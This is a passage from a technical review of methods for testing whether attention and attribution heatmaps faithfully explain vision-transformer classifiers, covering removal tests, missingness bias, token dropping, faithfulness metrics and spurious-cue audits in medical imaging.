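Unlike an ordinary removal test, ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the network that the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognizes cows by the grass around them, and its map correctly highlights the grass. If the experimenter removes the grass and retrains, the new network can learn the shape of the cow instead. Accuracy then stays high, and the map scores poorly even though it was right about the first network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may stay high only because other pixels carry the same information, but they consider a fall in accuracy good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original network.

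Later work found that ROAR also favours smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps brought its score level with those of two methods whose maps were already smooth. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD, a later test without retraining. Attention maps have one value per patch, which makes them smoother than pixel-level maps, so they could score better in these tests without being more faithful.

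### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random 16 × 16 patches in ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". The black squares look somewhat like a crossword. Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for this effect, in which the way content is removed pushes the prediction towards unrelated classes.

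The bias can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues ranked patches with LIME, a method that hides random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting class scores. They then blacked out the top-ranked patches. On the ResNet-50, a random ranking changed the predictions about as quickly as LIME's. When they ran LIME with eight different fill colours, the top patches for different colours agreed hardly more than random choices would.

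Blurring reduced the bias in the ResNet-50 but did not remove it. A blurred patch may also still provide evidence for the class, since Jain and colleagues could roughly tell what a photograph showed even after blurring all of it. In *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023) chose a stronger blur for their removal tests, reasoning that it makes pixels uninformative with few artefacts. The strength needed presumably depends on the size of the object, as with the wafer defects.

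### Dropping tokens

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the experimenter has to fill each removed patch with some value. A vision transformer can accept a shorter list of tokens. Jain and colleagues added the position vectors, deleted the tokens for the removed patches, and passed the rest to the first layer. This method needs no fill value.

With this method, a small vision transformer usually kept its prediction or changed it to a related class, even when large parts of the image were missing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows similar examples where transformers with dropped tokens recognize images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies after masking.

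The comparison changes both the network and the removal method, so Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the vision transformer. Blacking out patches caused much less bias there than in the ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens reduced it further. Painting over patches thus seems to be a smaller problem for vision transformers than the early experiments on convolutional networks suggest.

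They also retrained both networks with half the patches missing, an approach similar to ROAR. Retraining made the ResNet-50 much more robust to missing patches but barely changed how the transformer behaved with dropped tokens. For ImageNet classifiers like these, a removal test that drops tokens probably doesn't need retraining.

Medical images may be harder. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, the label changed to "healthy". They measured the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class c on masked and on intact images:

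bias = Σ_c p_masked(c) × log(p_masked(c) / p_intact(c))

The result is 0 if the frequencies do not change. For a two-class network, a shift from an even split to about 78% and 22% gives roughly 0.17.

| Treatment, on one set of medical images | Bias |
|---|---|
| Black patches | 0.170 |
| Blocking attention to the missing patches | 0.150 |
| Mean colour | 0.097 |
| Black patches, with a linear correction of the class scores | 0.009 |

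Blocking attention to the missing patches has nearly the same effect as dropping their tokens, and here it hardly helped. Part of the reason may be that "healthy" means the absence of a tumour, which makes it a reasonable answer when the mask covers the tumour. Some of the measured shift may therefore not be bias. However, Sridhar and colleagues found that the shift persisted when they avoided the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. The "none" class in the wafer audit has a similar problem, because its evidence is the absence of defects, and removing chips cannot remove that. Rollout's deletion AUC on ViT-Tiny was 0.593 for that class, compared with 0.094 for rings around the edge.

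The linear correction takes little compute because it adjusts only the class scores and leaves the network unchanged. Sridhar and colleagues fit it so that the prediction for a masked image matches the prediction for the intact one. It receives the class scores but not the mask, so it can offset a general drift towards "healthy" but not a reaction to one particular mask. It could also hide real effects in a removal test, because its target stays "tumor" even when the mask covers the tumour.

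### Transformer Input Sampling

Token dropping can also produce a heatmap. *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIS, which resembles RISE but removes tokens instead of darkening pixels. TIS turns the patch tokens into grids as ViT-CX does, but uses every layer instead of one, then reduces the grids to 1,024 by clustering. For each grid, it keeps the 98 patches with the highest values, drops the other 98, and records the class probability. A patch's score is the average probability over the runs that included it.

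Englebert and colleagues tested the maps on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with four fill values. The table gives insertion AUC, then deletion AUC, for the Base vision transformer. Like TAM, Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image, but it computes them for each pixel.

| Map | Mean colour | Black | Random values | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.52 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.09 | 0.66 / 0.39 |
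| RISE | 0.46 / 0.16 | 0.45 / 0.16 | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.45 |
| GAE | 0.43 / 0.15 | 0.41 / 0.14 | 0.39 / 0.13 | 0.61 / 0.44 |
| Attention rollout | 0.31 / 0.29 | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.55 / 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 / 0.08 | 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.15 / 0.06 | 0.69 / 0.31 |

The blur raises every score, but the first four maps keep the same order under all four fills. The fill value matters most for Integrated Gradients, which has the worst insertion score under three fills and the best under a blur. Its top-ranked pixels are scattered across the image, so they appear as specks when restored onto a blank background. On a blurred copy, they probably bring back enough fine detail for the network to recognize the object. Within a single network, the fill value seems to matter less when the maps have similar resolution. This is another reason to suspect that the reversal on the wafers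 came from comparing different networks.

Rollout's insertion and deletion scores are almost equal under every fill, as they would be if the patches were ranked at random. On DeiT with a mean-colour fill, its deletion score (0.41, where lower is better) was slightly higher than its insertion score (0.37). Rollout's success on the wafer maps does not carry over to these models.

TIS drops tokens to make its maps, but Englebert and colleagues scored those maps, like all the others, by painting over pixels. Their results therefore do not show how the maps would rank in a test that drops tokens.

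### What dropping tokens still disturbs

Dropping tokens avoids the need for a fill value but still has side effects. The remaining tokens receive more attention, as they did in the three-patch network. Suppose the class token gives 10% of its attention to itself and 90% to the patches. If the experimenter drops patches that received half of that 90%, the class token's weight on itself rises to 0.10/0.55, or about 18%. This changes the balance between its own content and the patches even if the dropped patches were irrelevant.

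The network also still has access to the shape of the gap, because the remaining tokens keep their position vectors. Dropping exactly the patches that cover a goldfish leaves a goldfish-shaped gap, much like the silhouette in Xie and colleagues' example.

A network that has always received 196 patches may also react to receiving only 50. Jain and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that this effect is small for ImageNet classifiers, but they trained with half the patches missing, whereas a full deletion curve removes all of them. Fine-tuning the classifier on masked images before testing it, as Covert and colleagues did, is safer, but the explanation then applies to a slightly different network.

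The choice of replacement also matters inside the network, as the register experiments showed. Swin-Tiny and similar networks need a complete grid at every stage, so the experimenter cannot drop their tokens. The most practical check for these networks is to repeat the test with several fill values and include a random removal order for each.

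## How the choice of metric changes the verdict on the same maps

Attention rollout easily beats a random order in some removal tests, but it can rank last on a different measure of faithfulness. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods on ViT-B/16, the Base vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. Rollout ranked last on one faithfulness metric and near the bottom on another, but it produced the most stable maps.

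The full benchmark covers eight image classifiers: ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and six newer transformers. The newer ones have no class token that attends to the whole image, so rollout runs only on ViT-B/16. AttnLRP has published rules only for the kind of attention ViT-B/16 uses. Nishankar and colleagues scored each map on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, measuring faithfulness, localisation, stability, concentration and computing time. They did not include raw attention, GAE or Transformer Attribution.

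### Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed that the drop in a model's output should be proportional to the total score of whatever the experimenter removes. Their metric, faithfulness correlation, works as follows:

1. Pick a random set S of pixels, always of the same size.
2. Add up the map's scores for those pixels.
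3. Replace the pixels with a fill value and record the drop in the class score.
4. Repeat with new random sets, then correlate the sums with the drops.

With mᵢ as the map's score for pixel i, the result is

FC = corr( Σ_{i in S} mᵢ , f(x) − f(x without S) )

where corr is Pearson's correlation, which equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Nishankar and colleagues used 20 random sets of 224 pixels per image. They ran the metric in Quantus, an open-source library of evaluation metrics, whose default is 100 sets and a black fill.

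Faithfulness estimate also correlates summed scores with drops, but it forms the sets by sorting the pixels by score and dividing them into consecutive groups, from highest to lowest. Nishankar and colleagues used groups of 448 pixels, which makes 112 groups in a 224 × 224 image. Quantus uses Spearman's correlation for this metric by default. Because the groups are already in ranked order, the scores then affect the result only through the order of the pixels.

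Nishankar and colleagues do not say which correlation they used, or whether each group stayed black while they removed the next. If the groups had stayed black, the drop would have grown steadily along the ranking, and nearly every map would have had an estimate far from zero. The published estimates are small, so the researchers probably removed each group on its own.

The table gives results for ViT-B/16. The plain gradient is the size of the class score's derivative with respect to each pixel. Input × gradient multiplies that derivative by the pixel's value, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

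| Map | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate | Change under noise (lower is more stable) | Top pixel inside the object's box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.023 | −0.120 | 0.090 | 64% |
| AttnLRP | −0.009 | −0.025 | 0.926 | 83% |
| Plain gradient | −0.027 | −0.050 | 2.692 | 65% |
| Input × gradient | −0.019 | −0.083 | 3.291 | 64% |
| SmoothGrad | −0.004 | −0.034 | 0.699 | 85% |
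| Integrated Gradients | 0.012 | 0.016 | 1.110 | 64% |
| Grad-CAM | −0.001 | 0.013 | 1.939 | 93% |
| Occlusion | 0.001 | 0.079 | 0.995 | 76% |
| RISE | −0.006 | 0.089 | 0.186 | 73% |

The stability score is the largest change in the map when the experimenter adds slight noise to the image. Rollout's 0.090 is the best score for any method on any of the eight models, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a blank map would never change. Rollout's maps were nearly flat, scoring 0.126 on a concentration scale where 0 means perfectly even, compared with 0.692 for AttnLRP.

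Flatness alone does not explain rollout's poor estimate, because RISE's maps were even flatter, at 0.023, and had the best estimate in the table. Shrinking all of a map's scores towards their average by the same factor also leaves both correlations unchanged.

AttnLRP scored near zero, which is surprising because it did so well in Bakish and colleagues' removal tests on DeiT-Base. One possible cause is that Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map before scoring it. A pixel with strong evidence against the class then ranks near the top, although removing it should raise the class score. This could hurt AttnLRP, Integrated Gradients and input × gradient, but not rollout, whose maps have no negative values.

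### Why faithfulness correlation barely separates the methods

Across all methods and models, average faithfulness correlation ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085. The scores for individual images had a standard deviation between 0.22 and 0.25. Correlations between pairs of unrelated lists of 20 numbers would have nearly the same spread, with a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23.

Nishankar and colleagues also ranked 11 methods on each model and ran a Friedman test, which checks whether some methods rank consistently higher than others. The p-value was 0.57 for faithfulness correlation, so differences this large would be common even if no method were consistently better. The p-value was 0.011 for faithfulness estimate, or 0.055 after correcting for the five tests run, which they treat as inconclusive.

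The test left out rollout and AttnLRP, which have results for only one transformer. It also cannot detect a method that is reliably good on one model and reliably bad on another, which matters because the benchmark's main finding is that rankings change between models. The scores near zero are therefore stronger evidence against the metric than the p-value is.

The size of the random sets probably explains much of the problem. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so each set covers 0.45% of the image, or about one pixel per patch. Suppose an object fills a tenth of the image, and a perfect map scores its pixels 1 and all others 0. A random set then contains about 22 object pixels, give or take 4 or 5. The metric compares images that have lost perhaps 18 object pixels with images that have lost 27, out of roughly 5,000. Any difference in the output would be tiny and easily hidden by the side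 effects of scattering black dots over a photograph. With the same map, a test that removes the most important pixels first would remove the whole object within the first tenth of the image.

Bhatt and colleagues warned that a sample of random sets may estimate the correlation inaccurately. Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* adds that the result probably depends on the fill value and on the size and number of the sets. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings they used. Removing random groups of whole patches would be a better test for attention maps, because it could remove a recognizable part of the object.

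Rollout's −0.023 is too close to zero to show that the map points the wrong way. With 1,000 independent images, the standard error would be about 0.007, so the value might differ from zero but would still be negligible. Some models may also have been tested on fewer images. For three of the eight, all 33 localisation scores are multiples of 0.02, which is what 50 images would produce but is very unlikely with 1,000. The ViT-B/16 scores do not have this pattern.

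The estimate of −0.120 is harder to dismiss. It means the groups rollout ranked higher tended to cause slightly smaller drops. But 448 pixels is less than two patches, so this test is close to single-patch occlusion and misses patches that can substitute for one another. A map could therefore do badly on faithfulness estimate and still find patches that matter together. Rollout may not find such patches on this model, since Englebert and colleagues found its insertion and deletion scores close to chance on a Base vision transformer.

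### The order of the scores and their size

Even without noise, these metrics can give different maps the best score. Suppose an image has four patches whose effects on the class score add up. The score starts at 1, and removing patches 1 to 4 lowers it by 0.32, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.10, respectively.

A "sharp" map gives the four patches scores of 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The order is right, but the sizes are badly wrong. An "even" map gives them 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.10, which is close to the true sizes but reverses the order of the first three.

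| Metric | What the experimenter removes | Sharp map | Even map | Preferred map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in most-important-first removal (lower is better) | Growing sets from the top of the ranking | 0.43 | 0.45 | Sharp |
| Faithfulness estimate with Spearman's correlation | Each patch alone | 1.00 | 0.20 | Sharp |
| Faithfulness correlation | Every pair of patches | 0.47 | 0.95 | Even |

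Removing patches in the sharp map's order gives scores of 1, 0.68, 0.38, 0.10 and 0, which average 0.43. No other order gives a lower average. Changing the sharp map's top value from 0.94 to 0.33 would not change this result, because the test uses only the order of the patches.

Faithfulness correlation uses the sizes of the patch scores. The sharp map gives patches 1 and 4 a combined score of 0.95 and patches 2 and 3 a combined score of 0.05, so removing 1 and 4 should lower the class score far more. But removing 1 and 4 lowers it by 0.42, while removing 2 and 3 lowers it by 0.58. The even map gives these pairs 0.38 and 0.62, which is close to the actual drops.

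Raw attention can easily resemble the sharp map, since softmax can turn modest differences between patches into large differences in weight. The ranking of patches may then be useful even when the sizes of the weights are not.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if they can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They argue that the right metric depends on what people take the explanation to mean, so the general idea of faithfulness can't settle the choice. Someone who uses a heatmap to choose which patches to inspect first needs it to rank the patches correctly. Concluding that a patch twice as bright matters twice as much also requires brightness to be proportional to importance, and a good removal curve doesn't show that it is.

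### Comparing groups of pixels in pairs

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, tried to include both order and size in one metric. Most of the team also worked on TokenTM. Their Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo, works as follows:

1. Sort the pixels by score and divide them into K equal groups, normally 10.
2. Add up the scores in each group to get s(G).
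3. Replace one group at a time with the image's mean value, leaving the others intact, and record the drop in the predicted class's probability.
4. For every pair of groups, take the difference between their summed scores. Count it as positive if removing the higher-scoring group caused at least as large a drop, and as negative otherwise.
5. Add up these signed differences and divide by the total of their absolute values.

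The result lies between −1 and 1. Ten groups make 45 pairs, and a mistake on a pair lowers the result more when the map shows a large difference between the two groups.

In the four-patch example, with each patch as a group, the sharp map scores 1.00. The even map scores 0.76, because its three misordered pairs contribute −0.08 and the other three 0.60, and the sum is divided by a total weight of 0.68. SaCo gives the maximum score to the sharp map even though the sizes of its scores are badly wrong. Wu and colleagues say that a larger gap in scores should go with a larger gap in effect, but the coefficient checks only which effect is larger. It uses the sizes of the scores to weight the comparisons, without testing whether those sizes are right.

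They applied SaCo to ten methods on ImageNet, averaging over ViT-B, the larger ViT-L and DeiT-B. The table gives five of them.

| Map | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Attention rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| GAE | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |

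The four attention-based maps rank in the same order for every number of groups, with the gradient-weighted ones well ahead. Raw attention scores twice as high as Integrated Gradients with 5 groups but lower with 20. The number of groups has no obviously correct value, yet it can change which map scores higher on the same metric.

With 10 groups, weighting the last layer's attention by its gradient raised the SaCo score from 0.184 to 0.378, while combining the layers without gradients raised it only to 0.245. The gain from the gradient was therefore about three times the gain from the other layers. In Chefer and colleagues' removal tests, the two changes brought more similar gains over raw attention. The comparison is rough because their last-layer map used the gradient to weight relevance instead of attention, and they used only one of the three models.

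SaCo removes only one group of patches at a time, so it can miss redundant groups, just as single-patch occlusion misses redundant patches. Cumulative removal handles redundancy better but mixes the effects of different groups.

### What a random baseline adds

Wu and colleagues also scored a random map, which gave each pixel an arbitrary value. Its SaCo score was near zero on all three data sets, while most real methods scored above zero. On the older metrics, all based on cumulative removal, the random map scored comparably to real ones and sometimes beat Transformer Attribution.

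For one photograph of a linnet, for example, the network's confidence fell by more than 0.9 after Wu and colleagues removed the top 30% of pixels, whether they ranked the pixels by Transformer Attribution, raw attention or the random map. The rest of each curve was almost the same, so all three maps got high scores.

They conclude that the older metrics fail to measure faithfulness. But the random map had an advantage because its pixels were scattered. Removing 30% of the pixels in random order damages every patch in the image, whereas removing them in the order given by an attention map takes out compact regions and leaves the other patches nearly intact. Integrated Gradients, whose top pixels are also scattered, ranked best on all three metrics that start by removing the most important pixels, and worst on the one that starts with the least important. One would expect these rankings if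 scattered removal does more damage regardless of content.

A fairer baseline would shuffle the map's own patch scores, so that the real and random maps remove regions of the same shape. When Covert and colleagues masked whole patches in both orders, last-layer attention clearly beat the random order on deletion, so cumulative removal can evidently distinguish attention from chance in that setting.

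A correlation-like metric must score a random map near zero, but doing so does not show that it can separate real methods. Faithfulness correlation would also average about zero on a random map, and it still failed to separate them. SaCo's rank correlations with the older metrics were only 0.18 to 0.22, compared with an average of 0.48 among the older metrics. This could mean that SaCo measures something the others miss, as Wu and colleagues suggest, or that it is noisier, which a near-zero score for a random map does not rule out.

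Localisation scores also need to be compared with a random baseline. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, rollout's top pixel fell inside the object's box in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random pixel. Grad-CAM scored 100% on this test with Swin-B, a transformer with windowed attention, but only 51% of its heatmap's total brightness lay inside the object's outline, compared with 18% for a random map. Its maps on Swin-B are therefore much better than chance but far from tracing the object, and the perfect score comes from the large boxes.

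### Which results can be compared across papers

Rollout has an AUC of 0.211 on wafer maps, a SaCo of 0.245 on ImageNet and a faithfulness estimate of −0.120 on ViT-B/16. We can't tell from these numbers whether rollout works better on wafers, because the metric, the model and the images all differ. Even two AUCs may not be comparable. Chefer and colleagues averaged accuracy, which changes only when another class becomes the top prediction, while Petsiuk and colleagues averaged the probability of one class, which can fall far before the predicted label changes. The fill value also differs between studies.

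Papers can also use the same name for different metrics. Wu and colleagues measure "comprehensiveness" by removing the least important pixels, so a low value is good. Shanklin and colleagues quote a definition from research on text that involves removing the important words, where a high value is good. Someone who combined results from both under one heading would reward opposite behaviour.

Two implementations of the same explanation method can also score differently. Nishankar and colleagues ran two implementations of Grad-CAM on the same vision transformer, and the average change under noise was 1.94 with one and 0.27 with the other. They attribute the gap to differences in the software and in the layer each version uses.

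Averaging over models also makes metrics harder to compare. Rollout beats raw attention in the SaCo results, which are averaged over three transformers, including DeiT. But raw attention beats rollout on DeiT in the TokenTM paper's ImageNet removal tests. The SaCo average doesn't show whether the metrics disagree about DeiT or whether the other two models outweighed it.

Papers can still support one another if each tests the same two maps, using the same model, images, metric and fill for both. GAE beat raw attention under those conditions in Chefer and colleagues' removal tests, in the TokenTM paper's tests and in the SaCo results. GAE's lead is therefore unlikely to come from a single metric, but the size of the lead in one paper cannot be assumed to hold in another.

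## Using the maps to check a model: spurious cues and medical images

Developers and hospitals sometimes use a heatmap to check whether a classifier relies on the right evidence. A chest X-ray classifier seems sound if the map is bright over the lungs. But if the map is bright over the text that a hospital prints in the corner, the classifier may have learned to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. Such text is a spurious cue, which correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but has no medical connection to it.

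Someone who judges a model by its heatmap can make two errors. A false clearance is approving a model that relies on a spurious cue, because the map is bright somewhere else. A false accusation is rejecting a model because the map is bright on the cue, even though the model ignores it. The three-patch network from the first section could lead to either error, since patch A had the most attention but patch B provided nearly all the support for the class. If A shows the lungs and B shows the text, the reader wrongly clears the network, and if the two are swapped, the reader wrongly rejects it.

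### An index of spurious cues

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* describes a test that doesn't use attention weights. The researchers drop one patch token at a time from a Base vision transformer and record how far its confidence in the correct class falls. This gives each of the 196 tokens an influence score. They then compare the tokens inside and outside the box around the labelled object, using two versions of a token spuriosity index (TSI):

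A-TSI = average influence outside the box / average influence inside it
M-TSI = largest influence outside the box / largest influence inside it

A value above 1 suggests that the network relies on something other than the object. Suppose an object covers four tokens with influences of 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Ten tokens lie outside the box. One falls on a watermark and has an influence of 0.20, and the other nine have no influence. M-TSI is 0.20/0.10 = 2, which flags the watermark. A-TSI is only 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, because the nine irrelevant tokens dilute the average. The researchers prefer M-TSI because averaging smooths out strong local effects.

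Three networks had the same design but were trained differently: one with labels, one with DINO, and one with MAE, a method that trains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of images. On 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for the label-trained network, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. Networks that give the same correct answers can therefore differ in how much they depend on the surroundings. In some of the high-scoring photographs, the influential tokens were those covering watermarks.

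A high M-TSI can wrongly suggest that a model relies on a spurious cue. Among correctly classified images, those of ping-pong balls, ice hockey pucks and space bars had the highest average scores for all three networks, between 2.56 and 4.99. These objects are tiny, and the rest of a keyboard is reasonable evidence for a space bar. The index also penalizes small objects by construction. If an object covers 10 of the 196 tokens and the influences are random, the most influential token lies outside the box about 95% of the time.

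A low score doesn't prove that a network ignores spurious cues either, because the index can miss a watermark that covers several redundant patches. The researchers acknowledge that they have not validated the index against known spurious cues. They also applied it to mammograms and found images in which fat tissue outside the breast influenced the prediction, but they show only selected examples.

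### What changes when attention replaces token discarding

Token discarding takes 197 runs of the network per image, while an attention map takes one. In an appendix, the researchers therefore computed both indices from attention maps and from Grad-CAM, then correlated these with the token-discarding indices. Each cell gives Pearson's correlation for the label-trained, DINO and MAE networks.

| Index and images | Attention maps | Grad-CAM |
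|---|---|---|
| M-TSI, all three networks correct | 0.308 / 0.613 / 0.288 | 0.213 / 0.331 / 0.201 |
| A-TSI, all three networks correct | 0.228 / 0.806 / 0.329 | 0.084 / 0.023 / 0.007 |
| M-TSI, at least one network wrong | 0.235 / 0.591 / 0.395 | 0.101 / 0.285 / 0.266 |
| A-TSI, at least one network wrong | 0.168 / 0.825 / 0.584 | −0.006 / 0.035 / −0.001 |

For the label-trained network, the correlation is 0.308, so the attention-based M-TSI accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the original index. Attention is a much better substitute in DINO, especially for A-TSI, but A-TSI is the version that missed the watermark in the example above. For M-TSI, attention accounts for only 38% of the variation even in DINO.

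The substitution can reverse the conclusion about an image. If the attention map in the example gave 0.30 to the brightest object token and 0.06 to the watermark, M-TSI would fall from 2 to 0.2, and an auditor would clear a network that depends on the watermark. The appendix doesn't include how often the substitution moves the index across 1, so the correlations can't be converted into error rates. The correlations may also overstate how well the two versions agree, because both use the same box, whose size affects them.

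Another experiment kept token discarding but replaced the human-drawn box with the most attended tokens. The correlation with the original A-TSI was between 0.67 and 0.84, though only for whichever number of tokens worked best. This substitution is riskier than the correlations suggest, because if the network attends strongly to a watermark, the watermark counts as part of the object and its influence lowers the index instead of raising it.

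The researchers suggest treating attention maps as illustrations rather than measurements, and advise against using them as a direct replacement for token discarding. Whether the two methods agree depends on how the network learned, and attention weights don't account for the mixing of information between layers. They also cite the high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues found, although they did not see them in their own networks.

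Token discarding is not a certain standard for judging the maps, so the researchers checked it by adding noise either to the features people had marked as relevant or to the rest of the image. The two tests agreed on whether a network relied on spurious cues in 60% to 80% of 4,375 images, depending on the network and the index. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, since if each test independently flagged 20% of the images, they would agree on about 68%.

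### Removing tokens until the diagnosis changes

Kang, Vankerschaver and Ozbulak (2025), in *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models*, used repeated removal to study classifiers that detect polyps in images of the colon. Their method, Token Insight, works as follows:

1. Drop each patch token in turn and record the network's confidence in "polyp".
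2. Permanently discard the token whose removal lowered the confidence most.
3. Repeat with the remaining tokens until the answer changes to "no polyp".

In one example, discarding tokens lowers the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.44, and Token Insight treats the discarded tokens as critical. Like MoXI's deletion search, this method can find partly redundant patches.

With repeated measurements, discarding 10 of 196 tokens takes 196 + 195 + … + 187 = 1,915 runs, and discarding all of them would take 19,306. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of tokens, so Kang and colleagues suggest reusing earlier measurements in future versions.

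One of the four networks was trained from scratch, and the other three had first learned from ImageNet through labels, DINO or MAE. The label-trained and DINO networks changed their answers after fewer patch removals than the other two. They may rely on fewer patches, but a network may also need more removals simply because it starts out more confident. In all four networks, confidence fell slowly at first and then steeply, perhaps partly because of the probability scale. If each removal lowers the score for "polyp" relative to "no polyp" by 1, confidence first falls from 0.99 to 0.97, but later from 0.73 to 0.50.

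Some critical tokens lay away from the polyp, particularly in the MAE network and the one trained from scratch. Kang and colleagues interpret this as shortcut learning. They may be right, but the search always selects the most damaging of nearly 200 removals, so it may also select tokens whose absence happens to disrupt the network. Keeping only the background tokens would be a useful check. If the network still classified the image as "polyp", it would be using something other than the polyp.

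Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, tested attention maps on the same collection of colon images. Medical experts drew boxes around the diseased area in 50 images. The brightest point of the last-layer attention map fell inside the box in 96% of images for both the MAE network and the one trained from scratch, 68% for DINO and 36% for the label-trained network.

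The attention maps therefore looked best for the two training methods that looked most suspicious in the token-removal examples. An auditor who relied on attention could have missed spurious cues in those networks and wrongly suspected them in the label-trained one. This only hints that both errors occur, because the two teams trained their networks separately and Kang and colleagues did not count how often critical tokens fell outside the polyp.

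### Testing seven kinds of map on breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined whether the maps shown with medical predictions pass removal tests. Their classifier labels an MRI scan of one breast as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. A DINOv3 vision transformer processes each slice of the scan, and a second transformer combines the slices. The researchers used 792 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Accuracy was only 57%, and the classifier found 53% of the malignant cases.

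They compared last-layer attention and attention rollout with five methods that use class gradients. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradient-weighted attention from all layers, much as GAE does. Grad-SAM also weights attention by gradients, and GMAR uses gradients to weight the heads in a rollout. HiResCAM, a version of Grad-CAM, multiplies features and gradients at each position before combining them.

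The first test removed the highest-ranked patches in four ways: filling them with black, filling them with white, filling them with the darkest value in each scan, and blocking them inside the transformer with attention masking. The black and white fills used values outside the range found in the test scans. The table gives deletion AUC, where lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
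|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

Filling the removed patches with black makes the test almost useless, because a random order scores nearly as well as the best maps. A few black patches are probably enough to disable the classifier. All the scores under the black fill are close to one third, which is the average confidence over the three classes that the classifier would have if it gave the same answer for every scan. With attention masking, the best maps beat the random order by 0.176.

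Poolpol and colleagues found the same top two methods in all four tests. The two changed places, but their confidence intervals overlapped each time. The results suggest that the type of removal mainly affected how clearly the test could separate good maps from a random order. This is a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the type of removal.

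With attention masking, they also compared maps for one class with maps averaged over all three classes.

| Map | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout, one class | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout, averaged | 0.409 | 0.537 |
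| Grad-CAM, one class | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged | 0.475 | 0.528 |

Last-layer attention is clearly better than a random order on deletion, so it contains some information about what this classifier uses. Gradient Attention Rollout does much better, but only when computed for a single class. When averaged across classes, its deletion score is almost the same as ordinary rollout's. This suggests that most of its advantage comes from being class-specific. The comparison does not fully isolate that effect, because the averaged maps also use the size of each gradient regardless of its sign.

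The deletion AUC for GMAR with attention masking is 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another, and needs correcting before anyone reuses it. The 0.412 figure is probably a copying error, because it and its confidence interval are identical to those for Grad-SAM.

In an audit, the most important mistake to avoid is judging a map by its appearance. For one malignant scan, every class-specific map highlighted the lesion, although the methods' average deletion scores ranged from 0.336 to 0.447. Grad-CAM produced the most diffuse map but tied for the best average score. Poolpol and colleagues recommend running removal tests, preferably with attention masking, before any clinical interpretation. They also recommend comparing class-specific maps separately from class-blind ones.

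Their study contains no known spurious cue, so it can't show how often a reader would make either error. It is mainly relevant to false clearance, because a map that covers the lesion looks like a reason to trust the classifier. A good faithfulness score doesn't show that the classifier is sound either, since a faithful map would also highlight a scanner artefact if the classifier relied on one.

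### When text in the corner attracts attention

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, give a likely example of how an attention map could lead people to wrongly conclude that a model relies on a spurious cue. They examined a Base vision transformer trained on everyday photographs. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one attention head gave the top left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre. When they replaced the corner with texture that matched its surroundings, attention to the lungs increased in those images.

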